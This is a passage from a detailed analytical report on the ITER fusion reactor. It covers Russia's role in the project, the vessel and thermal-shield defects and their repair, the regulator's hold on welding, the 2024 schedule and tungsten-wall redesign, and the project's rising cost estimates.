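Leaving saves a member less than it might seem, because it would still owe its contribution to construction, and it spends most of that contribution at home. Falkov said in July 2026 that 90% of Russia's contribution goes to Russian companies and research teams (Алешин (2026), in *Фальков*). A member that has delivered most of its hardware can get full access to the results by paying for the rest, which is a reason to continue even though past spending in itself is not.

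Russia also benefits diplomatically from ITER, one of the few places where its ministers and scientists still meet European counterparts as equals. This has probably become more valuable as other links have closed. The other members have a practical reason to keep Russia in. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, said in St Petersburg in December 2026 that if the expected Russian deliveries did not come, "we will stop" (Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026)).

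Bécoulet also said that nobody else supplies what Russia supplies, which is true of the domes but not of the gyrotrons. If Japan delivered its full 32, Europe and India their combined eight, and Russia nothing beyond the eight already on site, ITER would have the 48 it needs to begin operating in 2034. The shortage would come later, in the deuterium-tritium phase, and more powerful tubes could make up part of it. Fusion for Energy (2024) expected Europe's six gyrotrons to take six years and cost about €20 million. At that price, 24 replacements would cost about €80 million, which is little for a project of this size. Replacing the domes would be harder, because a new manufacturer would first have to prove that its design survives the heat. Russia delivered a full-scale prototype in December 2021 and was still preparing to deliver the first production dome four years later. Losing Russia would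 therefore stop ITER for some years, but probably not permanently.

This dependence is arguably a source of strength. No member can finish the machine alone, so each has a reason to keep delivering, even to governments it is in conflict with. The coil's voyage in November 2022 is good evidence of this. The members that left had little binding them to the project. The United States, which left in 1998, and Canada, which left in 2003, had signed no construction treaty, and Britain owed no components in its own name.

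The same dependence gives each member leverage over the others. There is no public sign that Russia has threatened to withhold parts, but the other members can take that possibility into account even without a threat. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the head of the Kurchatov Institute, said in December 2026 that Russians would take several management posts at Cadarache under an agreement with the project, according to Sputnik. If he is right, the appointments are hard to reconcile with the "minimised" influence that Jørgensen described a year earlier.

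On balance, the record since 2022 favours the first reading for membership. It is weaker evidence about the schedule, because ITER has not yet needed most of the outstanding Russian parts. Russia loses leverage with each delivery. It has none left over the coil and will have none over the divertor once all the domes have arrived, but the new gyrotron orders prolong ITER's dependence into the 2030s. Even after delivering everything it owes, Russia can still veto the treaty extension that the members have to approve by October 2036.

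## 2020 to 2026: defective parts, the nuclear regulator and the 2024 plan

From October 2020, ITER's managers publicly acknowledged that they would miss the date for first plasma in the 2016 schedule. ITER (2024) attributes the delay partly to the pandemic, which closed factories and held up shipping and inspections. It also admits to optimistic planning and quality problems in "design, manufacturing, and project culture". The worst of these problems affected the vacuum vessel and the thermal shield.

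### Vessel sectors with misshapen edges

The vacuum vessel consists of nine steel sectors of 440 tonnes each. South Korea eventually made four of them and Europe five. The edges of each sector slope so that two neighbours form a groove for the weld metal, which has to be even along its whole length. NEI Magazine reports that the finished sectors had gaps and misalignments of up to two centimetres. It attributes them to shrinkage during welding, when the weld metal contracted as it cooled and pulled the sectors out of shape.

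ITER knew about the deviations before it installed anything, but in May 2022 its crews lowered the first complete module into the pit where the tokamak will stand. A module consists of a vessel sector, its thermal shield and two toroidal field coils, and weighs about 1,100 tonnes. According to *Status of ITER* (Abreu and Pitts, 2026), engineers then reassessed the joints and decided that welding them in the pit would be too difficult. The module had to come out so that workers could reach the edges. It also had to come out because its thermal shield could not be repaired while it sat between the vessel and the coils. Crews lifted the module out in 2023 and took it apart.

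Welders repaired the edges by adding metal, mostly by hand, where the steel fell short. Portable milling machines then cut the surface to the right shape. Barabaschi reports that four sectors were finished by mid-2025 and that work continued on two more, one from each manufacturer. The fault was therefore not confined to one country's factories. The repairs were complete by May 2026.

### Cracked pipes in the thermal shield

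The thermal shield is a set of steel panels that keeps heat away from the magnets. Helium at about −193 °C flows through pipes welded to the panels. Inspectors found three leaks in delivered parts of the shield. The cause was stress corrosion cracking, in which a chemical attacks metal under strain. Bending and welding had strained the pipes, and manufacturing had left chloride residues on them.

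The reaction is slow, so a pipe could pass an early test and leak years later. In an assembled machine, helium would have leaked into the vacuum that insulates the magnets. Abreu and Pitts write that the defect would have made the finished tokamak inoperable, so finding it during an inspection was fortunate, though expensive.

ITER decided to replace all the pipes, about 23 kilometres of them by NEI Magazine's count, because nobody could practically remove cracks that had already spread. Workers stripped off the old pipes and machined 2 millimetres from the panels near the welds to remove the chloride. They checked the panels for cracks with a fluorescent dye and welded on pipes of a more corrosion-resistant steel. They also removed the panels' silver coating and polished the bare steel until it radiated so little heat that it no longer needed the coating. The shields that line the cryostat,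 the outer vacuum chamber around the whole machine, had the same fault. Some were already trapped behind other components, so ITER is leaving their old pipes unused and adding new ones.

### Why the regulator refused permission to weld

French law treats ITER as a nuclear installation. ITER needed approval from the safety regulator (then called ASN, and ASNR since 2025) before it could weld the first vessel sectors together. In January 2022 the regulator refused to lift this hold point.

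The regulator had three concerns. ITER had not shown that its shielding would protect people well enough from neutron radiation. It was also unclear whether the concrete slab under the tokamak had enough margin to carry the weight of more shielding. Finally, ITER had to show that it could weld the misshapen sectors soundly. Welding would have made all three problems harder to correct, because the vessel is a safety barrier and engineers can't easily take it apart once it is welded. ITER has since had to prepare two files on these subjects, one on radiation protection and the tokamak's supports and the other on the vessel.

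The refusal came four months before crews lowered the first module. The hold applied to welding, so ITER could continue lifting, and its managers presumably expected to settle the matter soon. But they knew that the edges were out of tolerance and that they had no permission to weld them. Even judged by what they knew then, the lift looks like a mistake, because it put a module that had taken 18 months to assemble where nobody could repair it.

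### Barabaschi's reforms

Barabaschi succeeded Bigot as director-general in late 2022. He reorganized the central staff, began rebuilding relations with the regulator, and renegotiated major contracts, including those for assembly. An expert panel studied what had gone wrong with the vessel and the shield. During the repairs, staff rechecked the assembly instructions against what they had learned from the first attempt.

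Assembly resumed in September 2024 and went much faster. The first module of the new series took 7.5 months and the second took 6.5. ITER also ordered a second machine for turning heavy components upright, so that crews could prepare two at once. Some of the improvement would have come with practice under any management. But managers also seem to have become more willing to discuss the kind of failure that Madia's team found staff afraid to raise in 2013, since ITER (2024) named project culture as a cause of the defects.

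The regulator has also become more accommodating. Barabaschi's team proposed exempting the vessel from European rules for pressure equipment, arguing that magnetic forces, not pressure, determine how strong it has to be. According to ITER (2026), the regulator had agreed by June 2026. The vessel is still under full nuclear safety oversight, but ITER avoids a second set of procedures designed for other equipment.

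### What the Council endorsed

Barabaschi submitted a new baseline to the ITER Council in June 2024. It replaced the beryllium wall with a tungsten one and added about €5 billion in costs. The Council did not adopt the plan at that meeting but kept it under review, and let the project use it as a working reference while the members did their own analyses. The American-led review of the schedule dates from the same year.

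In November 2024 the Council "endorsed the overall approach" on the basis of the analyses "carried out so far" (ITER, 2024). It also asked the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies to keep reducing risks and costs, and to divide the project into phases with a formal checkpoint between them. It approved a 2025 budget that matched the new plan.

A year later, Barabaschi said the Council had signalled overall approval of the schedule and had approved the costs to the end of 2028, subject to approval by the members' governments. The schedule runs to 2044 and beyond, so this does not commit the members to pay for the whole plan. The approved spending stops about six years before research is due to begin, and each government still has to fund its share.

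### The new dates

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Brief first plasma at 0.1 million amperes | 2025 | dropped |
| Start of research operation | – | 2034 |
| Deuterium fusion | about 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic field and plasma current | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of the deuterium-tritium phase | 2035 | 2039 |
| Plasma gain of at least 10 | after 2035 | 2044 |

The first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a short test in hydrogen, at less than a hundredth of ITER's full current. The divertor and the blocks that shield the vessel would not have been ready, so crews would have had to reopen the machine and complete it in stages. Once the repairs had delayed assembly, there was little reason to keep a test meant mainly to produce a plasma early. ITER will now install the divertor and shield blocks first and start with a machine that can do research.

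ITER (2024) describes a three-year delay to full magnetic energy and a four-year delay to deuterium-tritium operation, rather than a nine-year delay to first plasma. That is a fair way to compare the science. But the ITER Organization had treated first plasma as its main milestone for over a decade, and it called the scientific value of the first-plasma test "relatively minimal" only when it abandoned the date.

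Under the new plan, crews close the cryostat in March 2033. The plan then allows 18 months for testing the systems together, including six months of contingency. Research starts in October 2034 and lasts 27 months. It begins with hydrogen, moves on to deuterium in H-mode at half the full magnetic field, and ends with hydrogen at full field and current. The machine then shuts down for two years of further assembly.

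The milestones for 2039 and 2044 are more modest than they seem. The deuterium-tritium phase consists of campaigns that start every two years from September 2039, and the first concentrates on hydrogen plasmas. High-performance plasmas containing tritium come in the second campaign, from September 2041, with a target of 100 megawatts for 50 seconds. The target for the third is 500 megawatts at a gain of 10, again for at least 50 seconds, which is the result due in 2044. In the fourth campaign, from September 2045, operators will try to extend this to 300 seconds, the lower end of ITER's original goal.

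### Licensing in steps

The earlier approach required ITER to show in advance that it would be safe throughout its operating life. This was difficult because nobody knows how much radioactive dust the plasma will produce, how much tritium the walls will retain or how often components will fail. Under the new approach, the regulator sets hold points, and ITER updates its safety report at each one with what it learned in the previous stage.

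The phases are divided mainly by the number of neutrons the machine produces. The first deuterium-tritium phase is allowed to produce about 3.5 × 10²⁵, roughly 1% of the total planned for ITER's lifetime. Each reaction releases one neutron, so a 300-second pulse at 500 megawatts produces about 5 × 10²². The allowance therefore covers some 650 full pulses, which should be plenty to reach the main goal. Evidence from those pulses would then support the application for the remaining 99%.

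Stepwise licensing suits an experiment whose hazards depend on physics that nobody has yet observed. It also means the members will spend most of the construction money before the regulator decides whether ITER may run at its full planned output.

### Cold tests for some of the magnets

The project was similarly cautious with the magnets. A faulty coil would be extremely hard to replace once it was inside the machine, so ITER built the test facility it had approved in 2023. Technicians cool a toroidal field coil to 4 degrees above absolute zero over two weeks, test it with current for three weeks, then warm it up again.

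The tests can reveal leaks, poor joints and common design faults, but they cannot certify each installed coil. By mid-December 2025, when the test facility was due to be ready, crews had already put three modules, containing six of the eighteen toroidal coils, into the pit. ITER planned to test only about five toroidal coils, including the spare. Those bound for the machine run at 34,000 amperes, half their working current. They experience only a quarter of the full force from their own field, because that force grows with the square of the current. The spare will run at the full 68,000 amperes in 2027 or 2028, with a steel structure to stop it bending, because a coil on its own lacks the support the tokamak would provide.

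### Seven modules out of nine

| Module | Maker of the vessel sector | Lowered into the pit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | South Korea | April 2025 |
| 6 | South Korea | June 2025 |
| 5 | Europe | November 2025 |
| 8 | South Korea | January 2026 |
| 4 | Europe | May 2026 |
| 1 | South Korea | July 2026 |
| 9 | Europe | November 2026 |
| 2 and 3 | Europe | due in the first half of 2027 |

The seventh lift, on 25 and 26 November 2026, was the first that required crews to fit a module between two others. According to ITER's account in Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), they lowered the module 14 centimetres outward from its final position because the gap is wider further from the centre, and paused regularly until it stopped swaying. The clearance at the sides still fell to 48 millimetres. Europe's last vessel sector had reached the site by early October,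 according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), so all nine sectors are now at Cadarache.

The next job is to weld the nine modules into one ring. *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (Hochwarth, 2026) describes a plan to use twelve robots, which must not distort the ring as they work. ITER originally planned to join sectors as they arrived, but now it will position all nine and weld them at the same time, which should help the contracting welds balance one another. The change also let assembly continue without permission to weld, so the regulator's hold has delayed the project less since 2025 than it otherwise would have. The drawback is that all nine modules will be in the pit before ITER makes the first joint.

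The regulator has to be satisfied with both safety files before welding can begin, and ITER planned to submit the one on the vessel in 2026. In its June 2026 statement, the Council welcomed progress on licensing but did not announce permission to weld.

### What the performance indices measure

ITER tracks its progress with two ratios. Managers give every task a planned value, which is the amount the baseline budgets for it. The earned value is the planned value of the work that crews have actually completed. Then

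$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\text{earned value}}{\text{planned value to date}}, \qquad \text{CPI} = \frac{\text{earned value}}{\text{actual cost}}$$

Barabaschi gives a schedule performance index of 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, which means the project did about as much work as planned. The cost performance index was 1.1, which means the completed work cost about 9% less than budgeted. According to ITER (2026), the project had reached 192 major milestones by the end of June 2026, against 188 planned.

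These are good results, especially beside the 52% of milestones that ITER met in 2013. But they measure progress since January 2024 against the 2024 baseline, which already includes the earlier delays. If ITER meets every date in that plan, its schedule index will be 1.0 and the deuterium-tritium phase will start in 2039, four years later than in the 2016 plan and twelve years later than the official date as of 2013. To recover the lost time, the index would have to stay far above 1 for years. A 2% lead on milestones, if it lasted until research starts in 2034, would save less than three months.

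The schedule index also combines work from across the site, so finishing easy tasks early can hide a delay to a critical one. Progress on the modules is better evidence, because ITER (2025) identifies their assembly as the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. By November 2026, assembly was about six months ahead of schedule. ITER will keep that lead only if it gets permission to weld in time and the joints fit.

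### A shortage of cash

A larger threat to the plan appeared in the summer of 2026. In Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), three unions of EU staff quote internal messages about a forecast shortfall of €170 million a year, about a fifth of the ITER Organization's annual income. They attribute the shortfall to lower cash contributions from several members between 2026 and 2028. The unions were protesting against dismissals and had reason to make management look bad, but their figures and dates are specific. The lower contributions are also consistent with the American accounts, which show no new cash for ITER in 2026.

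According to the unions, the Council agreed in June to postpone work on about twenty systems, which would save around €200 million by the end of 2028, and told Barabaschi to cut staff. He expected to lose 6 to 8% of posts, or roughly 65 to 90 people from a staff of 1,091. In its public statement from the same meeting, the Council praised the project's execution and mentioned neither measure.

Managers mainly postponed tasks that are off the critical path or have time to spare, and they hope to catch up before 2029 if the money returns. The start of research in 2034 may therefore be unaffected. But the postponements leave less time in the schedule to deal with another faulty component, and the unions say that some of the dismissed specialists left without a successor or a handover. The indices give little warning of a funding shortfall, because they measure completed work and not whether members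 will pay for the rest.

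## 2023 to 2026: replacing the beryllium wall with tungsten

ITER's designers chose beryllium for the first wall because a plasma can hold a fair amount of it without harm. A beryllium atom has only four electrons and loses them all in a hot plasma, leaving a bare nucleus that radiates little energy. Beryllium also binds oxygen, which removes a troublesome gas from the vacuum. *Design, Manufacture and Initial Operation of the Beryllium Components* (Riccardo, Lomas and colleagues, 2013) reports that JET's operators found restarting the plasma much easier with beryllium than with their old carbon wall.

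Work on ITER's beryllium wall was well advanced when the project switched to tungsten. *Status of the Beryllium Tile Bonding Qualification activities* (2020) describes tiles 8 to 10 millimetres thick, on panels that Europe (50%), Russia (40%) and China (10%) were to supply. Barabaschi reports that manufacturers had completed several full-scale prototypes before the switch.

### Why the project gave up beryllium

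Beryllium is toxic, so the precautions crews needed would have slowed assembly. It also melts at 1,287 °C, compared with 3,422 °C for tungsten. According to *The new ITER baseline, research plan and open R&D issues* (Loarte, Pitts and colleagues, 2025), with a beryllium wall the defences against disruptions would have had to work almost every time above about 7 million amperes (MA), less than half of ITER's full current. Otherwise, melted beryllium could shift, change the path of electric currents through the wall and cause panels to break.

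Beryllium also erodes, so the project might have had to replace many worn panels after the first three deuterium-tritium campaigns. The eroded beryllium would have settled elsewhere in the vessel as dust and as layers that trap tritium. ITER would also have needed a tungsten wall eventually, to test a material that power plants could use. *Plasma-wall interaction impact of the ITER re-baseline*, by Pitts, Loarte and colleagues, describes replacing one water-cooled wall with another as extremely complex and costly. ITER's *The Machine* adds that avoiding this replacement will greatly reduce radioactive waste.

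Physicists had long known that beryllium was toxic and had a low melting point, but by 2023 they had learned much more about running tokamaks with tungsten walls. ASDEX Upgrade had had a tungsten wall since 2007, and WEST in France and EAST in China had followed. Pitts and colleagues think an earlier switch would have put ITER's goals at far greater risk. The vessel repairs probably helped too, by giving the project time to develop new panels.

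### How tungsten cools a plasma

A tungsten atom has 74 electrons and never loses all of them in ITER's plasma. According to *Fusion research in a Deuterium-Tritium tokamak* (2025), a tungsten ion keeps perhaps 18 electrons at 10 keV and 6 in the hottest plasmas. Collisions keep exciting these electrons, which radiate the energy out of the plasma. ITER can therefore tolerate only a few tungsten ions per 100,000 electrons, about a thousandth of the beryllium concentration it could tolerate.

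Tungsten enters the plasma by sputtering, in which a fast particle hits the wall and knocks out an atom. Deuterium and tritium are too light to remove much. The main cause is neon, which operators must inject to protect the divertor. Some of the freed tungsten becomes charged, hits the wall again and releases more. In the worst case that Pitts and colleagues calculated, sputtering would remove 0.4 grams of tungsten from the wall each second, though about nine tenths would settle back on it. In present tokamaks, the wall releases only 10 to 20% as much tungsten as the divertor but can contaminate the core as much, because most atoms from the divertor fall straight back.

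Collisions with the fuel ions then tend to carry tungsten towards the centre, especially when neutral beams supply fuel there. If the tungsten radiates more power than the centre receives, the centre cools. Tungsten radiates more efficiently in a cooler plasma, so the temperature can collapse. Experimenters on EAST caused such a collapse by moving the microwave heating away from the centre. *Theory-Based Integrated Modelling of Tungsten Transport* (Fajardo, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the same kind of runaway build-up in a simulation of ASDEX Upgrade.

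They expect ITER to behave differently. Its core will be hotter, so ions will collide less often, and its beams will add little fuel at the centre. Turbulence should therefore spread the tungsten evenly. At the edge, the steep rise in temperature should push tungsten outwards. Experimenters have seen this effect on JET, but it is rare in present machines.

The danger in ITER is the total radiation. A plasma stays in H-mode only while enough power flows out through its edge, and power radiated from the core does not contribute to that flow. On ASDEX Upgrade, H-mode was steady when the flow was at least 1.5 times the threshold for H-mode, which typically meant the core radiated no more than 40 to 50% of the heating power.

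In present tokamaks, frequent edge bursts (ELMs) flush tungsten out of the plasma. In a burning ITER plasma they may instead mix it inwards, because tungsten should be denser outside the steep edge layer than inside it. Operators will therefore have to suppress the bursts completely. However, the magnetic field that does this could weaken the outward push on tungsten.

### Boron for the start of each pulse

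Each ITER pulse will begin with the plasma touching the inner wall for up to about 10 seconds. Simulations show that tungsten sputtering partly limits itself during this phase, because the sputtered tungsten radiates heat, which cools the plasma edge and reduces further sputtering. *Progress of joint ITER/EAST experiments with tungsten plasma-facing materials* reports behaviour consistent with this on EAST, where the plasma radiated a constant share of its power over a wide range of densities. But oxygen can add enough radiation to stop the plasma from heating up, and a tungsten wall does not absorb oxygen as beryllium does.

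ITER will therefore coat the wall with boron, which binds oxygen. Operators will fill the vessel with helium and a little diborane, a gas of boron and hydrogen, and run an electric discharge through it for about 11 hours. The discharge breaks up the diborane and leaves a boron layer about 50 nanometres thick. The plasma strips this layer from the most exposed surfaces within a few pulses, so it will not keep tungsten out of the plasma. In sheltered areas the layer lasts much longer and can keep taking up oxygen.

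Hobirk, Angioni and colleagues (2025) tested starting plasmas without boron in *Tungsten Limiter Start-Up Experiments in Different Boronization States in Support of ITER*. On ASDEX Upgrade, they could not sustain a plasma in about 60 attempts, partly because safety limits restricted the microwave heating. On WEST, pulses lasted at most 1.5 seconds before the first boron coating and ran for 10 seconds immediately after it. They concluded that starting without boron carries "some risk of complete failure".

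Puetterich (2025) notes that an uneven boron coating on ASDEX Upgrade was as good as an even one, contrary to earlier calculations. This matters because ITER will have few electrodes in its first campaign, and the thickness of its boron could vary tenfold around the ring.

It is less certain how long the benefit will last. On ASDEX Upgrade, pulses in which the plasma rested on the outer wall became impossible after three days of experiments with the uneven coating and five with the full one, and Hobirk and colleagues could not find the cause. The problem took about a second to develop, so it did not affect the machine's normal start-up, which spends only 0.4 seconds against the wall, but ITER's start-up will need much longer there. Results from WEST are more encouraging, because it ran for two more months on one uneven coating. ITER can renew its boron at most every two weeks, because its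 main magnets have to be off during the process.

Boron also brings back some of the trapped-fuel problem. The plasma erodes the coating and redeposits it along with fuel, mostly in the divertor. If operators renew the coating every two weeks, Pitts and colleagues estimate that boron could trap 320 to 380 grams of tritium by the end of the first deuterium-tritium phase, compared with about 30 grams in the tungsten. They assumed one fuel atom for every two boron atoms, which is more fuel than the few tokamak measurements suggest.

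Baking the vessel would release little of the tritium from thick layers. The plan therefore sets aside 15% of the time in deuterium-tritium campaigns for removing it, for instance by aiming the plasma's exhaust at the deposits to heat them. This should leave about 95 to 114 grams of tritium. The problem is still easier to manage than with a beryllium wall, which would have kept eroding, because operators control how much boron they add.

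### More microwave heating

The new plan also changes the heating, mainly by adding microwaves tuned to electrons (electron-cyclotron heating). The table gives the power in megawatts.

| Heating system | 2016 plan, deuterium-tritium | New plan, first campaign | New plan, first deuterium-tritium phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwaves | 20 | 40 | 60–67 |
| Radio waves | 20 | 10 | 10–20 |
| Neutral beams | 33 | – | 33 |
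| Total | 73 | 50 | 103–120 |

Microwaves can heat the centre of the plasma directly. During start-up they should prevent tungsten from gathering there, as they do in present tokamaks. At full power they will mainly replace radiated energy to keep the plasma in H-mode. In *Change of Wall Material from Beryllium to Tungsten*, Loarte, Pitts and colleagues (2025) expect the core to radiate about half its heating power in some early attempts at high gain. Partly for this reason, the project is adding 20 megawatts of microwave heating after the first campaign.

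Radio waves will play a smaller role at first because electric fields near their antenna can speed up ions and increase sputtering. Loarte and colleagues expect the antenna to add about a tenth as much tungsten as the rest of the wall. *RF-Specific Tungsten Erosion and Global Transport in ITER under Neon Seeding* (2026) has since modelled this source in more detail. The project will add the second 10 megawatts only if tests in the first campaign go well.

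### A temporary wall and a thicker final one

A disruption may melt the surface of the uncooled wall planned for the first campaign, but it cannot cause a water leak. The panels store heat in their mass, which limits strong heating to about 30 to 50 seconds. Designers plan to use solid tungsten only where disruptions are likely to strike, and cheaper tungsten alloys or coatings elsewhere. Early estimates suggested that disruptions at plasma currents up to at least 10 MA would not cause widespread melting, even if the pellet injectors did not fire. Newer simulations raise this limit to 15 MA, ITER's full current.

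Operators can practise with this wall. The added microwaves will let them try H-mode in deuterium, so the project has dropped the helium plasmas it had planned for this purpose. Operators will vary the gap between plasma and wall to measure its effect on contamination. *The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan* (Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues) says that in the next phase they will develop each high-power plasma in deuterium before repeating it with tritium, which saves much of the limited neutron allowance. The project may later add a third neutral beam for the longest pulses.

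This practice will help only partly with the final wall. Pitts (2026), in *Physics basis and status of the ITER tungsten First Wall*, reports that the final wall takes so long to procure that engineers have to design both walls in parallel. Factories have already made more than half of the shield blocks behind the panels, so the new panels must fit blocks designed for beryllium. Hunt (2025) calls it "a delicate balance" to finish the design while testing it and making parts.

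Runaway electrons are the greatest danger to the final wall. They penetrate the tungsten and can overheat its joint with the copper alloy that carries the cooling water. The armour will therefore be 12 millimetres thick where the electrons are most likely to strike and 6 millimetres elsewhere. *Thermal resilience of the ITER tungsten first wall to runaway electron impact* found the extra thickness essential.

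The protection is still only partial. The wall could take a runaway current of up to 9 MA without leaking if the strike lasts a millisecond and many panels share it, but only 2 to 4 MA if the strike lasts a tenth of a second, even with the heat spread evenly around the ring. A severe strike would also melt or vaporise several millimetres of tungsten, so the same panel could not survive many of them.

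### Is the risk to the tenfold gain low?

Pitts and colleagues conclude that the tungsten wall poses a low risk to the goal of a tenfold gain. They calculated how much tungsten the wall would release, then simulated its effect on the core. With 50 megawatts of heating, the gain stayed at 10 even in their worst case. With about three times as much tungsten, the core radiated 70 megawatts, the plasma needed 90 megawatts of heating to stay in H-mode, and the gain fell to about 6.

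More recent simulations by Loarte and colleagues give similar results. In the cases with the most tungsten, the core radiates about 80 megawatts, and keeping the fusion power at 500 megawatts takes 70 to 90 megawatts of heating, which corresponds to a gain of 7.1 to 5.6. Even a badly contaminated ITER could still produce a burning plasma, but it would miss its main goal.

Pitts and colleagues made some deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They ignored the tungsten that falls straight back onto the divertor, and they used an older plasma shape that sits closer to the wall. But they also assumed that operators will have suppressed the edge bursts. The largest uncertainty is the thin plasma next to the wall, whose temperature largely determines how much tungsten comes off. They tried temperatures of 10 and 20 electronvolts, and acknowledge that no one can determine from theory which is right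 for ITER.

Fajardo and colleagues also found that ITER could comfortably reach its goal with up to one tungsten ion for every 20,000 electrons. That result depends on the edge pressure reaching its highest stable value, 130 kilopascals. When they lowered that pressure by 20% to represent a plasma without edge bursts, confinement fell to about 85% of the standard formula's value. That alone would cut the gain to about 6, according to the relation between confinement and gain in the section on the 2001 design. The plasma would also heat itself less and so tolerate less tungsten. The risk from tungsten is therefore low only if confinement is good, and the unfavourable newer forecasts of confinement make it a greater concern.

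Neon narrows the operating range further. *Predicting core transport in ITER baseline discharges with neon injections* (2025) found that plasmas could reach a gain of 10 without overloading the divertor when the effective charge, a measure of impurity that equals 1 in pure hydrogen fuel, was between about 1.6 and 1.75. More neon dilutes the fuel too much, while less neon lets too much heat reach the divertor. The heating also had to stay between 75 and 100% of the planned power.

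Other researchers are more worried than the project. Varadarajan (2025), in *Integrated Modelling of Tungsten Erosion, Transport, and Radiation in WEST Geometry*, expects core contamination to be "a major concern for the operation of ITER". WEST radiates a nearly constant share of its power regardless of how much it is heated, which suggests that extra microwave heating may help less than its power implies. *Effects of Tungsten Radiative Cooling on Impurity, Heat and Momentum Transport* (2026) notes that tungsten can change how a plasma carries heat and impurities even without causing a disruption.

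The microwaves may also have a drawback, because they heat electrons, while fusion depends on hot ions. *Development of Steady-State Operation Scenarios* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ions in EAST can stay far cooler than the electrons, and calls this "a direct threat to fusion performance". ITER should have less of this problem, since its plasma will hold heat much longer and give the electrons more time to warm the ions. EAST has also produced encouraging results for ITER, including steady H-mode plasmas lasting about 100 seconds with a boron-coated metal wall.

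## What ITER has cost in money and time

The 2024 plan that introduced the tungsten wall also added about €5 billion to ITER's cost. Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general, would not give the new total. According to Banks, he blamed the complexity of a project whose members contribute mostly components rather than money.

### Estimates and promised dates

The table lists the estimates that the project and European bodies have made since 2001. (The United States' estimate of its own share rose from $1.1 billion to $6.5 billion.) The totals for 2001 and 2010 come from Banks, and the 2016 total comes from Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (2026). Most of the European figures come from the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings* (2025) and Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026).

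Two rows are partly inferred. Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors concerns* (2018) reported that construction costs had risen by more than €5 billion, or 82%, since 2010. That implies a 2010 cost of about €6 billion, so the auditors must have meant Europe's contribution, not the whole project.

| Date | Made by | Estimate | Prices | What it covers | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation |
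|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | ITER design team | €5 billion | converted from 1989 dollars | construction, all members | 2016 | – |
| 2010 | ITER project | about €15 billion | not stated | construction, all members | 2019, then 2020 | 2027 |
| 2010 | European Union | about €6 billion | probably 2008 | construction, Europe's share | 2019, then 2020 | 2027 |
| 2016 | ITER project | about €20 billion | not stated | construction, all members | 2025 | 2035 |
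| 2017 | European Commission | €18.2 billion | 2017 | Europe's ITER obligations and related work to 2035 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2018 | European Court of Auditors | at least €11 billion | probably 2008 | construction, Europe's share | 2025 | 2035 |
| End of 2023 | Fusion for Energy | €21.2 billion | 2023 | all Europe's ITER obligations and related work | 2025 | 2035 |
| July 2024 | ITER Organization | €5 billion extra | not stated | the new plan | dropped; research from 2034 | 2039 |
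| End of 2024 | Fusion for Energy | €25.8 billion | 2024 | as for 2023 | research from 2034 | 2039 |
| End of 2025 | Fusion for Energy | €27.6 billion | 2025 | as for 2023 | research from 2034 | 2039 |

These figures cover different periods. The Commission's €18.2 billion stopped at 2035, while Fusion for Energy's latest total runs to 2042 and includes €0.6 billion for later years. Part of the rise since 2017 therefore comes from counting more years of spending. The original target date for first plasma is also uncertain, since NEI Magazine gives it as 2018, not 2016.

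Europe's cost estimate rose by €1.8 billion during 2025, but roughly €0.5 billion of that came from switching to 2025 prices. The real increase was about €0.9 billion in 2008 values, the unit Fusion for Energy uses for monitoring. A little under half of this reflected the 2024 plan. Most of the rest was for a building to service radioactive components and treat waste, and for risks on DONES, a separate facility for testing reactor materials.

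### Why there is no single total

Members earn a fixed credit for each component they supply, so the ITER Organization never receives most of the bills. The members pay these in their own currencies, and not all members publish what they spend.

Outsiders estimate the total construction cost by scaling up the figures from Europe, which publishes the most. Europe owes 45.46% of construction, so dividing Fusion for Energy's 2025 total of €25.8 billion by 0.4546 gives about €57 billion. But the €25.8 billion also covers operation, joint projects with Japan, and DONES. Only €23.3 billion of it is for building ITER, which scales up to about €51 billion.

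The larger problem is that 45.46% is Europe's share of the values agreed in the treaty, not of actual spending. Scaling up Europe's costs assumes that every member's costs grew as fast. They may not have, because Europe constructs the buildings, prepared the site and pays to move other members' components from the port to Cadarache. American costs provide a rough check. Europe's €23.3 billion covers five elevenths of the project, or €4.7 billion for each eleventh. The United States expects to spend $6.5 billion on its one eleventh, which is about €5.7 billion at $1.15 to the euro. These are the two members that publish detailed budgets, and their costs differ by about a fifth. Costs in China or India could differ much more.

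A figure of $65 billion also circulates in the United States. ENR's *ITER Magnet Milestone Tests Fusion's Construction Supply Chain* reports that ITER officials dispute it because members contribute mainly finished systems. The US share, one-eleventh of that total, would be $5.9 billion. That is within the Energy Department's 2017 range, so the $65 billion figure appears to come from similar scaling.

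The officials are right that such totals are imprecise, but the project is still expensive. The European and American construction budgets alone come to about €29 billion and cover six elevenths of the work. If the other five members spent half as much per eleventh as Europe, the total would be about €41 billion. If they spent as much as the United States, it would be €57 billion. That range can't be narrowed further using the published budgets. ENR also quotes about €22 billion as the Commission's current figure, but this cannot be the cost of the whole project, because Europe expects to spend more than that on its own part of construction.

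### The auditors' warning

The European Court of Auditors approved Fusion for Energy's 2024 accounts but drew attention to Europe's cost estimate, which had risen by €4.2 billion in a year after adjusting for inflation. The auditors attributed the rise mainly to the 2024 plan and noted that the ITER Council had never formally approved it.

The €4.2 billion is far more than €2.3 billion, which would be Europe's share of the €5 billion that Barabaschi announced for the project. Some of the difference is probably earlier cost growth that the accounts did not yet include. The auditors had found the 2023 estimate "substantially underestimated" because it still relied on the milestones and cost assumptions of 2016.

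The auditors listed four risks that they thought Fusion for Energy was not tracking properly.

- ITER could lose its relevance, because its main results now come closer to the end of the project and other countries' fusion projects are advancing.
- The legal basis could run out. The new plan moves the end of the project from 2042 to 2059, and the treaty expires in 2042. A French decree of 2012 also requires the reactor to be in operation before April 2037, unless France grants an extension.
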